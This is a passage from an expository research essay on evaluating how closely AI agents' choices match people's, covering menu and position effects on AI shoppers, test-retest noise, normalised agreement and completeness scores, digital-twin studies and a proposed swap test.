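Llama 4 Maverick chose mostly by rating when the ratings differed. When the ratings were equal, it behaved almost exactly like the AI that looks only at price. A tester who used only one of these sets of pairs would get a misleading picture of how it chooses.

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product shown about 94% of the time. Its agreement rate with a person would therefore be about 94% if a tester always showed the person's favourite first, and about 6% if the favourite always came second.

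Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents were much more easily swayed than people, for whom only the nudge had a statistically significant effect. Some of that gap may come from averaging across participants. If one participant hunts for bargains and another distrusts cheap products, the effects of price on their choices cancel out, whereas the table's figures for each model describe a single chooser.

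When agents were given a one-line description of the user as being on a tight budget, they let price override almost everything else. An agent like this may match a thrifty person's choices on most menus, but not on those where a slightly higher price would buy something much better.

Allouah and colleagues found similar effects on larger menus. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash pages of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. All three models preferred the top row but differed in which columns they favored. If Claude Sonnet 4 picked a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would pick the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double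 its price without losing picks.

For a product with 10% of the picks, a rating 0.1 stars higher raised its share to 15–20%, depending on the AI model. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the 10% share to 20–43%, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%. A 1% price increase cut a product's picks by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to estimates for human shoppers. These figures come from a statistical model that follows the Luce rule, so they leave out any effects of near-duplicates and decoys.

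More recent models are also easy to sway. Halimeh and colleagues had 3,600 agents, running on six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy groceries from a mock online shop. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. The researchers balanced which product they promoted, so without a nudge the agents picked that product half the time. When it was preselected, they kept it 92% of the time with reasoning off and 86% with reasoning set to high. When the page showed it as having the highest customer satisfaction, they picked it 96% and 98% of the time. These effects were larger than in the human experiment the study was based on.

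If a person sees the plain page and their agent sees one with a product already selected, they may choose differently even if they have the same tastes. A strong nudge could also push two very different choosers to the same product.

### When the AI writes the menu

Sometimes the AI decides which options the person sees. A travel assistant might find 200 flights and show the user three. If a tester compares the person's pick with the AI's pick from those three, the agreement rate doesn't reflect the flights the AI left out. Suppose the agreement rate is 90%, but the AI leaves out the person's favourite of the 200 flights on 40% of trips. The person then gets their favourite on at most 60% of trips. To discover this, the tester would have to show people the full list at least sometimes.

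But a helpful shortlist doesn't have to follow the person's own ranking. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies a mathematical model in which an AI picks a shortlist and a person who sometimes makes mistakes chooses from it. In one example, Alice is choosing between three routes, and only the best one has any value to her. On her own, she picks it 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best route for it the other 10%. She can still make that mistake if the AI shows her the top two routes, but she always chooses correctly if it shows her the best and the worst.

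So Alice does better with an AI that swaps her second and third choices than with one that shares her ranking. The researchers prove more generally that when only the person's favourite has any value, the most helpful AI ranks it first and everything else in the reverse of the person's order. This AI would score very low on a test that compared whole rankings.

This result depends on the second-best route being worthless. The AI in the model can mistakenly leave out the best route, and a second-best route that is almost as good would then be valuable to Alice. Song and colleagues show that disagreement about options near the top can make the person worse off, particularly if the person's own judgment is unreliable. Moving the favourite below a less valuable option always makes the person worse off.

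*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents an economic model of shopping platforms in which what stands out to a shopper depends on which products they are comparing. An assistant can rank every product correctly and still show the shopper a pair from which they choose badly.

### Choosing better menus

In the first example, the $3 pairs can show whether an AI shares the person's trade-off between price and quality or looks only at price. The 80 easy pairs can't, because either kind of AI would pick the same products from them. Menus like the $3 pairs, on which rival explanations predict different picks, are diagnostic menus.

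Suppose either kind of AI slips on 5% of menus. On a $3 pair, an AI that shares the person's trade-off matches them 95% of the time, and an AI that looks only at price matches them 5% of the time. A single match therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the shared trade-off by 19, and two matches multiply them by 361. Eighty matches on easy pairs don't change the odds, because both kinds of AI match the person equally often on those pairs.

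A tester can learn more by raising the price of one option until the chooser switches. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this method to measure how much sellers' claims influence AI shoppers. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added claim at least 95% of the time in six tests, so the claims looked about equally strong. But it switched away from one of those products when the price rose by 1.6%, and stayed with another until the price had risen by 21.4%. Finding the person's switching point the same way would show how far apart the person and the AI are, even if they agree on every equal-price menu.

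Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, varied price and quality separately. They gave 12 language models cues that make people more willing to pay for quality, such as that the shopper was paying with a gift card. All 12 chose the premium product more often, as people do. A theory of human choice predicts that these cues make a chooser both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Among the ten models whose sensitivities the researchers could measure, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue. Comparing only the models' choices with people's would have missed this difference.

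Diagnostic menus are deliberately unusual, so the agreement rate on them may be much lower than in everyday use. If an AI matches a person on every easy pair and no $3 pair, it should score about 95% in a shop where 95% of pairs are easy, and about 50% where half are easy. Reporting a separate rate for each type of menu avoids having to choose between the diagnostic rate and the everyday one.

The tester should also shuffle the options separately for the person and the AI. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products about 65% of the time when the products differed in little except their order. If a person had the same habit and saw the products in the same order, the person and GPT-4o would agree on 54.5% of such pairs. Shuffling separately would reduce this to 50%.

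An agent that always takes the first option will still score about 50%, so the tester should show it each menu in both orders, as Norman and colleagues did. Allouah and colleagues found that telling the agent to ignore position is not enough.

The tester can also give credit for picks that are as good as the person's own, or nearly so. The simplest way is to ask the person, before they see the AI's choice, which other options they would have been equally happy with. Any of these counts as a match, so the colour of the bus no longer matters. If the tester has the person's utilities on a suitable scale, a pick that is only slightly worse can earn partial credit.

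Chance agreement has to be calculated with the same rule for what counts as a match. On a menu with a car, a red bus and a blue bus, an AI that picks at random matches a bus passenger's exact choice a third of the time. If either bus counts as a match, it matches two thirds of the time.

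## How high can the rate go when people are inconsistent?

In an agreement rate, the person's pick counts as the one right answer for each menu. But people often pick something else when they see the same menu again later. Test-retest agreement measures how often a person makes the same choice both times.

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) asked 80 students to choose one lottery from each of ten pairs. Each lottery paid one of four amounts, depending on the roll of a four-sided die. The students saw every pair three times in the same form, with other questions in between, and nobody told them that questions would repeat. Ninety percent changed their choice on at least one pair.

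Nearly all the changes came on four "hard" pairs. In one of these, the first lottery paid 6, 84, 105 or 200 tokens and the second paid 54, 60, 117 or 135, with 20 tokens worth a dollar. Between 39% and 51% of the students changed their choice on each hard pair. On each of the other six pairs, where one lottery was clearly better, at most 6% did.

These figures imply test-retest agreement of about 70% on the hard pairs and 99% on the others. A student who changes their choice over the three rounds must have picked one lottery twice and the other once, so two of the three comparisons between rounds are mismatches. Test-retest agreement therefore depends on the menus as much as an agreement rate does, and a tester comparing the two has to measure both on the same menus.

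### Noise, mixing on purpose and changes of mind

Someone given the same choice twice may choose differently the second time because they misjudged one of the options, because they like variety, or because their preference has changed. An agent should probably ignore the misjudgments, but it should respect the wish for variety and adapt to the changed preference.

Agranov and Ortoleva argue that much of the inconsistency is deliberate. Later in the experiment, they asked seven of the questions three times in a row, and told the students they were doing so. The students had no time to forget anything or change their minds, yet 71% gave different answers at least once. Switching could not earn them a share of both lotteries, because the experiment paid out on only one randomly drawn round. When offered the chance to let a coin decide for a fee of one token, 29% of the students accepted at least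 once. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had changed their answers between repeats said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (*Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, 2025) think that noise explains most inconsistency when the repeats are spread out. They point out that the average payments of the two lotteries in a hard pair differed by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the "easy" pairs, so a small error of judgment could reverse a choice on the hard pairs only. Closeness in average payment can't be the whole explanation, though. In one of the remaining pairs the difference was only half a token, but one lottery could never pay less than the other, and just 6% of the students changed their choice.

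Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran a more direct test. In Zurich, 103 people chose between the two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, four times per pair, with the repeats spread out. Then, for each pair, they picked an urn of four balls, each ball standing for one of the two lotteries, so someone who wanted a three-to-one mix could ask for it. People picked a mixed urn 25% of the time. If they had been mixing on purpose in the first part, their four earlier choices should have had similar proportions to the urn, but the two matched in only 15% of these cases. Someone choosing at random each time, with the same odds as their urn, would have matched it about 40% of the time. The most common combination was a three-to-one urn from someone who had picked the same lottery all four times.

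So some people like to mix their choices when a question makes it easy, but this explains little of the inconsistency between choices made at different times. That inconsistency is what matters for most tests of AI agents, which don't ask a person the same question three times in a row.

Opinions take time to change, so comparing people's consistency over short and long gaps can help detect real changes of mind. Park and colleagues found that participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers after two weeks, and compared this consistency with that of panels that had answered the same questions two years apart. Consistency was higher over two weeks on 108 of the 131 questions they could compare, which suggests that people do change their minds over two years. But questions with less stable answers over two years also tended to have less stable answers over two weeks, when few opinions would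 have changed, so much of the instability is probably noise.

The time between a person's first choice and the retest should therefore match the time between the AI learning their tastes and acting on them. If an agent learned a person's tastes in January and shops for them in June, a two-week retest will overstate how much of what it learned still holds.

### Why a perfect copy doesn't get the best score

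Suppose a person picks option A 70% of the time and option B the other 30%, at random. A perfect copy of this person would do the same. The two would both pick A on 49% of occasions and both pick B on 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time. An AI that always picks A would agree with the person 70% of the time.

The person's test-retest agreement is also 58%, because the person on another day is as good a copy as anyone could make. The AI that always picks A scores 12 points higher, so test-retest agreement is not a ceiling on how often an AI can agree with a person.

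If someone choosing between two options picks their usual one with probability p, a copy of them agrees with them at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², while an AI that always picks the usual option agrees at a rate of p. The difference is largest when p is 75%, at 12.5 percentage points. It can be larger when there are more options. Someone who picks one option 40% of the time and each of four others 15% of the time would agree with a copy 25% of the time and with the AI that always picks the usual option 40% of the time.

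Which AI is better depends on why the person's choices vary. If their B choices are slips, an agent that always picks A serves them better than a copy that reproduces the slips. But if A is curry, B is pizza, and the person likes a change now and then, the agent that always picks A would order curry every week and serve them worse, despite its higher agreement rate.

For a simulation, the copy is better whatever the reason. If a researcher simulated 100 such people, the copies would correctly predict that about 30 would pick B, while the AI that always picks A would predict that none would. A researcher who chose the simulation with the higher agreement rate would therefore choose the less accurate one, but could catch the mistake by comparing how often the AI and the person pick each option.

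The 70% limit applies only to an AI that can't tell when the person will pick B. If B is pizza, and the person orders it whenever it rains and never otherwise, an AI with a weather report could match them every time.

### The life-stories study

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people agreed with each other, with an AI, and with their own earlier choices (test-retest agreement). All three measures used the same kind of menu, a pair of life stories with the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

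The researchers started from 28 stories of three to five paragraphs, half about women and half about men. Each covers a whole life, including work, family, friendships, income and the cause of death. The researchers also published a sample story that they did not use in the study, about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, never marries and dies of meningitis. They varied the details of the 28 stories at random. The main character died at any age from 60 to 90, and household income ranged from a third below to a third above what was typical for the occupation. Some versions also had a sentence about hardship at work or about good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs of stories.

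The participants were Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. In March and April 2025, 3,050 of them passed checks for rushing and for using AI, and each chose between the options in six pairs. About four weeks later, 2,162 of them gave usable answers to six more pairs, including one they had already seen. The researchers weighted the answers to resemble the adult population, which left 2,907 people and 29,748 choices.

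GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, chose from the same pairs. One version had to answer immediately, and the other could reason first. The researchers instructed it to answer as an adult American but gave it no other information about the participant. They ran it before publishing any of the human results, so it could not have learned them from its training data.

The study reports correlations, which convert easily to agreement rates here. Because people chose each story about half the time, the correlation equals the share of choices that agree minus the share that disagree. A correlation of 0.22 between two people therefore means they agreed 61% of the time and disagreed 39%. The table gives all the rates, including two that follow from the researchers' statistical model.

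| What we compare with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A random guess | 50% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering at once | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The story that most people truly prefer (from the model) | 71% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 74% |
| The story that this person truly prefers (from the model) | 85% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues call this striking, but they warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do. The example of the copy shows why. A model that consistently picks the popular story can match a person more often than another participant does, because the other participant's own tastes and slips add disagreement.

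### Separating noise from differences in taste

To estimate how much of the disagreement comes from noise, the researchers assume that people follow their true preference on some choices and pick at random on the rest. If 30% of choices are random, a person follows their true preference both times on 49% of repeated pairs (0.7 × 0.7). They agree with themselves on all of those pairs and, by chance, on half of the other 51%, which gives a total close to the observed 74%.

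Noise alone can't explain why two people agree only 61% of the time. If everyone had the same preferences, two people would agree as often as one person does with themselves. In the model, the gap comes from differences in taste. On the average pair of stories, an estimated 80% of people truly prefer one story and 20% the other. Randomness in their answers reduces the share who choose the more popular story to 71%.

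An AI that always picked the majority's true preference would thus agree with people 71% of the time. GPT-5.4 is also slightly inconsistent, repeating its own choice 92% of the time when answering at once and 94% when reasoning first. This lowers its highest possible agreement rate to about 69%. The researchers estimate from the shortfall below that limit that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference on 86% of pairs when answering at once and 92% when reasoning first. They treat its choices on the other pairs as coin flips, half of which would match the majority's preference by chance.

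These two estimates are very imprecise, with standard errors of 12 and 13 points. A 95% interval for either would run from roughly 65% to above 100%. GPT-5.4 may always identify the story most Americans prefer, or it may do no better than chance on a third of the pairs.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another run added the participant's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life. Neither addition changed the agreement rate much.

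Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's agreement rate but made its choices less like people's in another way. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much income a longer life, or a life without hardship at work, was worth. Both values were within 50% of people's when GPT-5.4 answered at once, but between 50% and 150% off when it reasoned first. However, when it answered at once, it favored whichever story came second, about five times as strongly as people favored the one that came first.

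### How far above test-retest agreement is the ceiling?

The last row of the table doesn't appear in the study, but it follows from the noise model. A predictor that knew each person's true preference would match the 70% of choices that follow it and half of the 30% that are random, or 85% in total. That is 11 points above test-retest agreement, because either choice can be random in a retest, but only the person's choice can be random when compared with the predictor's.

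The 85% figure depends on the assumption that every choice is equally likely to be random. The students' lottery choices didn't fit that assumption, since they hardly ever wavered on the clear pairs and often did on the hard ones. Suppose instead that people never waver on 49% of the life-story pairs and have no preference on the other 51%. Their test-retest agreement would still be 74%. The best possible predictor would also score 74%, because it would be right only half the time on the pairs where people have no preference.

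These two cases are the extremes. If T is test-retest agreement on two-option menus, and the person's two choices are independent, the best achievable agreement rate lies between T and

(1 + √(2T − 1)) / 2

With T at 74%, the range is 74% to 85%. To narrow it, a tester has to repeat each menu several times and see whether the switching is concentrated on a few menus. People who remember their first answer may repeat it just to be consistent, which would make T too high.

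### Two ways to adjust for inconsistency

Since 100% is out of reach, researchers often rescale the agreement rate. The simplest method is to divide it by test-retest agreement:

Normalised agreement = A / T

For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, this gives 68% / 74%, or 91%. That looks close to perfect partly because the ratio doesn't correct for chance agreement, and a random guess gets 50% / 74%, or 67%. The ratio can also go above 100%. The AI that always picks A in the earlier example would score 70% / 58%, or 121%.

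Careless participants also make the AI look better when its agreement rate is divided by test-retest agreement. If people had answered the life-story questions at random 60% of the time instead of 30%, the noise model implies that their agreement with GPT-5.4 would have fallen to 60%. Test-retest agreement would have fallen further, to 58%, so the ratio would have risen from 91% to 104%.

The other method starts from a baseline. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, define a model's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in the data that it captures. With B for the agreement rate of a simple baseline and M for the best achievable rate, it is

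Completeness = (A − B) / (M − B)

The researchers write the formula in terms of prediction errors, but it gives the same result for agreement rates. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with chance agreement as the baseline and 100% as the ceiling, so an AI can't be expected to reach a kappa of 1 with an inconsistent person, however well it knows them.

In an example from *Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2020), people play 86 simple games for the first time and choose one of three actions in each. Random guesses about their choices are wrong 66% of the time, predictions from a theory of how people reason about their opponents are wrong 40% of the time, and the best possible predictions are wrong 32% of the time. The theory reduces the error rate by 26 points from random guessing, out of a possible 34, so it is 76% complete.

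The best possible prediction in that example is the action that most people chose in each game. Its accuracy is a sensible ceiling for a theory about people in general, because no one could predict more from the game alone. But if we want to know whether an AI understands one particular person, that same accuracy should be the baseline.

The choice matters a great deal. Here is the completeness of GPT-5.4 with reasoning, which agreed with people 68% of the time, under five pairs of benchmarks from the life-stories study:

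| Baseline | Ceiling | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (50%) | Majority's true preference (71%) | 86% |
| Random guess (50%) | Same person's later choice (74%) | 73% |
| Random guess (50%) | Person's true preference (85%) | 51% |
| Another person's choice (61%) | Same person's later choice (74%) | 51% |
| Majority's true preference (71%) | Person's true preference (85%) | −20% |

The last row is negative because GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than always picking the majority's preference. Only this row tests for knowledge of the individual, and GPT-5.4 had no information about the individual to use. The third row means that, in the noise model, GPT-5.4's picks match people's true preferences about 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

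A completeness score also doesn't show the raw error rate. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, Fudenberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be very good for predicting whether a stock will rise but terrible for predicting the movement of a planet. An agent could be 95% complete for someone whose choices are nearly random and still choose differently from them almost half the time. When the baseline and the ceiling are close together, small sampling errors in either can also change the score greatly.

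The result also depends on the measure of error. Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations closed 59% of the gap on personality traits when measured by correlation, and 51% when measured by the average size of the errors.

Estimating the ceiling is the hardest part. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, explains that a lookup table of the best prediction for each menu can do this when the data contain many choices from each one. That works in a laboratory where hundreds of people face the same lotteries, but estimating one person's ceiling requires that person to choose from the same menu many times. Few people would put up with this, so most studies will have only one retest. They can still report the raw agreement rate, the baseline and the test-retest agreement next to any normalised score, so that readers can see how it was calculated.

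## Does agreement show knowledge of this person or of people in general?

In the life-stories study, GPT-5.4 matched people's choices 68% of the time without knowing anything about them as individuals. It only had to pick the stories that most people would like. An AI that does have information about a person may still be mostly picking what most people would like, and its agreement rate won't show whether it is.

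To find out, a tester can compare the AI's agreement rate with a generic baseline, the rate reached by predictions that use no information about the individual. The gain over the baseline is what the personal information added.

### From a random guess to a demographic profile

A random guess is the easiest baseline to beat. Picking the most popular option on each menu is usually much harder to beat, but it requires data on other people's choices. A third baseline is the same AI answering the same questions with no information about the person. Because the model is the same, any gain over this baseline must come from the personal information.

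The most demanding baseline is the same AI given only the person's demographics, such as age, gender and race. It uses some information about the person but can't distinguish between people with the same profile. If an AI given hours of personal material doesn't agree with the person more often than this baseline does, the additional material hasn't improved its choices.

In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a new version of their study that allows all these comparisons. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild the simulations of 1,052 American adults and tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as public spending, religion, family and confidence in institutions.

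Random guesses matched 35% of people's answers. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, which requires no AI, matched 59.3%. When the AI was given each person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party, its predictions matched 60.4%, only about one point more.

The researchers also ran the AI for 200 participants without giving it any personal information about them. Their figures imply that it matched about 57% of the answers these people gave at the retest. That is slightly worse than choosing the most common answer to each question, probably because the AI has to guess which answers are popular, while the most common answers are calculated from the participants' own responses. Researchers who have no responses yet can sometimes use an older survey instead. On the 132 questions that allowed a comparison, the most common answers in the public 2022 survey matched 56.3%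 of participants' answers, against 57.2% for the most common answers in the study's own sample.

Detailed personal material made a much bigger difference. With a person's interview transcript, the AI matched 69.4% of their answers. With their answers to other survey questions and a personality questionnaire, it matched 69.3%, and with the transcript and those answers together, it matched 72.8%. A short paragraph that people had written about themselves didn't help, as the AI matched 59.7% of answers with it.

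Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and surveys, along with their answers to the same questions it would have to predict. This raised its agreement rate from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they fine-tuned it with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys, it reached only 62.2%. So even after the model had learned how hundreds of other people answered each question, most of its gain over guessing the most common answer depended on the personal material.

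### How much of the score is personal?

The table gives two scores for each prediction. Normalised agreement is the prediction's agreement rate divided by 79.5%, the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. Completeness is the share of the gap the prediction closes between the baseline of always guessing the most common answer and that 79.5% ceiling.

| Prediction | Agreement | Ratio to retest | Share of gap closed |
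|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | below zero |
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| AI with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| AI with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| AI with interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic version is 76% as accurate as people are at reproducing their own answers on a retest. But giving everyone the most common answer is 75% as accurate, and the demographic version closes only 5% of the gap between that baseline and the retest. The full simulation scores well on both measures, so it clearly used information about the individuals.

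However, some of the information the full simulation used did not hold for long. Its survey material came from the same round of the study as the answers it was predicting. When the researchers scored it against people's answers two weeks later, its agreement rate fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, while the demographic version's rate hardly changed. If the most common answer did equally well in both rounds, the full simulation closed about 56% of the gap on the later answers, not 67%.

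An AI can also match a person because the person has already told it the answer. The researchers dropped 27 questions that the interviewer had asked in almost the same words, then had Claude check 200 of the transcripts against the remaining questions. The interviews stated the person's answer to 10.5% of those questions, and stated or implied it for 41%. For example, someone who mentioned being on disability for about 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. Where the interview neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview version was still about 5 points ahead of the demographic version, compared with 9 points overall.

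Looking up an answer can be what a user wants. An agent that remembers that someone is vegetarian doesn't need to infer it. But the 5-point lead is the better guide to how an AI will do on menus the person has never discussed.

Another check is to look only at the questions where the personalised AI answers differently from an AI told nothing about the person. The full simulation differed from this generic answer on about 36% of questions. On those questions, it matched the person 67% of the time, while the generic answer matched them 25% of the time or less. The demographic version differed from the generic answer less often, and when it did, it matched the person only 49% of the time.

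### Games played for money

The same personal material did not improve predictions of how people played five economic games. Participants made choices that could affect a real bonus, such as how much of $5 to share with a stranger. Most of the choices were amounts, so Park and colleagues measured the average distance between the AI's choice and the person's on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The distance was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey, which was not a statistically significant difference. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave 0.28, and using people's own choices from two weeks later gave 0.21. The fine-tuned model reached 0.24 by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

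One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. About 64% of participants cooperated. The demographic version predicted that 98% would, and matched 63% of individual choices. The interview version predicted 75%, much closer to the actual rate, but matched only 60% of choices because it was poor at identifying who would refuse.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show how people see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. This failure matters for AI agents because the games were the part of the study most like an agent's job. An AI that has learned a person's opinions may still be poor at predicting what they will do with their money.

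### Digital twins in 19 new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about the value of personal detail. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The questions cover personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and reactions to classic psychology experiments, and took people nearly two and a half hours on average to answer. The dataset's creators had found that digital twins built from it were 72% accurate on questions not used to build them, which was 88% of the accuracy with which people matched their own earlier answers when asked again. But they hadn't compared these twins with ones built only from demographics.

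Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, including the experiment on decoys and compromises. They then asked the people's twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, the same questions. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job.

The researchers scored each twin's answer by how close it was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the answers are one step apart out of a possible six, so the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers call this accuracy, but it isn't an agreement rate, and an AI can score high by choosing answers near the middle. If people's answers were spread evenly across the scale, an AI that always chose the middle would score about 0.75.

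The table shows average closeness and average correlation across people. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people on the same question.

| What the twin was told | Closeness | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no AI | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographics and 500 other answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

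Twins given no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twins' gain in closeness over random answers. Using over 500 of the person's answers instead of 14 demographic facts increased closeness by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant. On average, the full twins were also closer to the twins given no information (a distance of 0.175) than to the people they were supposed to represent (0.252).

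The researchers tried several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its random variation set to zero had the highest average correlation, 0.232. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes another analysis of the Twin-2K-500 twins, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. That analysis included too few people to rule out a gain in correlation.

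### Why correlation can rise when closeness doesn't

In the table, the extra answers raised the correlation by about a third but barely changed closeness. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Twins given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, so closeness is the same, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control.

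An error that all the twins share, such as answering one point too high, doesn't affect correlation, but it lowers both closeness and agreement rates. In this example, no twin matches its person exactly, so both kinds of twin have an agreement rate of zero.

If 90% of people choose the same option and every AI twin chooses it too, the agreement rate is 90%, even though the twins' answers don't distinguish one person from another. Peng and colleagues count the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own answers as zero in such cases.

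Shared errors are only part of the explanation, because a weak correlation can't improve closeness much even without them. Suppose a tester starts by predicting the average answer for everyone, then uses the twins' answers to adjust each prediction as well as a straight-line formula allows. If r is the correlation across people, the typical error (the root mean square error) shrinks to

√(1 − r²)

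of its original size. With r = 0.20, it is 98% of the original, a reduction of just 2%. It takes a correlation of about 0.87 to halve the error.

On one question about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full material, while closeness rose from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues describe closeness as virtually unchanged, which understates the improvement a little, since the average distance fell by about a seventh, from 0.108 to 0.093. Improvements tend to look small on this measure because even poor predictions score high.

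Which measure matters depends on the task. A charity deciding whom to ask for a donation needs to know who is more likely to give, so correlation across people is the right measure. An agent buying a coat for one customer has to get that customer's choice right. If it picks the wrong coat, the customer isn't helped by the fact that its predictions would rank a thousand shoppers correctly.

Some studies report a different correlation, calculated across one person's answers to many questions. It measures how well the AI predicts, for instance, that this person is more agreeable than anxious. If many people have similar profiles, an AI can get a high correlation mostly from general knowledge of people. On five personality traits, Park and colleagues' demographic version already had an average correlation of 0.73 within each person. Their interview version had 0.83 within each person but only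 0.56 across people.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they rebuilt the Twin-2K-500 twins with newer models. Average accuracy ranged from 68% to 72% across models, and correlations within each person were medium to large. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

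### Why the two studies disagree about personal detail

The difference in measures explains some, but not all, of the disagreement between Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' full simulation had a correlation across people of 0.64. They estimated this for the opinions underlying the answers, which tends to give a higher figure than correlating the answers themselves, but it is still far above Peng and colleagues' 0.20.

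The interview and survey raised agreement by 12.1 points over demographics when Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, an older model, and by 12.4 points with Claude Opus 5.5. A better model therefore doesn't explain the gain either. Survey answers alone added about 9 points, so the interview wasn't essential.

The most likely explanation is that the material in the first study was much more relevant to the questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey partly from other answers to the same survey. For example, the AI was given a person's view of sex between teenagers when it predicted their view of sex before marriage. The twins in the second study predicted reactions to new articles, products and job offers from personality tests and puzzles.

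Results from ordinary machine learning support this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained a standard prediction program on the same 500 answers and on up to 650 other participants' responses to each new question. Its average correlation was still below 0.29. Park and colleagues trained a similar program on their survey data, and it matched 72.6% of answers, almost exactly as many as the full simulation. So the Twin-2K-500 answers seem to contain little information about the new outcomes, whether a language model or another program uses them. If people would have answered the new questions differently on another day, even perfect knowledge of each person would not have raised the correlation much.

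The economic games also fit this explanation. The material in the first study had little to do with the choices in those games, and the full simulation's average correlation across people was only 0.11, compared with 0.44 when people were retested. Zhang and Ma found further support by varying the information they gave the twins before a personality test. Twins given only the answers most closely related to the traits did nearly as well as twins given everything, while twins given only demographics did worse.

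Peng and colleagues also object that outsiders can't check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions, because the interview data aren't public. The newer version of the study partly answers this by describing the screening for overlap and estimating how often the interviews gave away an answer, but the transcripts remain private. Five of the study's researchers founded or own shares in companies that use AI to simulate people, although they collected the data before those companies existed. An independent team would need to repeat the interviews to settle the matter.

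### The swap test

Comparing an AI's agreement rate with a baseline can miss knowledge of a person. Suppose Ana picks the most popular option on 80% of menus. An AI that always picks the popular option matches her 80% of the time. A second AI picks the popular option as often as Ana does and correctly predicts half of her unusual choices. It matches her on a popular option on 70% of menus and on an unusual one on 10%, so its agreement rate is also 80%, and it seems to have gained nothing from knowing about Ana.

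The swap test scores an AI built for one person against another person's choices from the same menus. Suppose Ben also picks the popular option 80% of the time, but his unusual choices are unrelated to Ana's. The AI that always picks the popular option matches Ben 80% of the time, as it did Ana. The second AI matches him only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2², for two-option menus). This 12-point drop from its 80% match with Ana is evidence that its choices reflect something specific to her.

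With many people, a tester can compare each AI with its own person and with everyone else:

Swap gap = average agreement with the AI's own person − average agreement with other people

The average agreement with other people is also a good estimate of chance agreement, C in the formula for kappa, because it reflects how popular each option was on each menu. To check whether the gap could be luck, a tester can randomly reassign the AIs to people thousands of times and count how often the shuffled pairs agree at least as much as the real ones.

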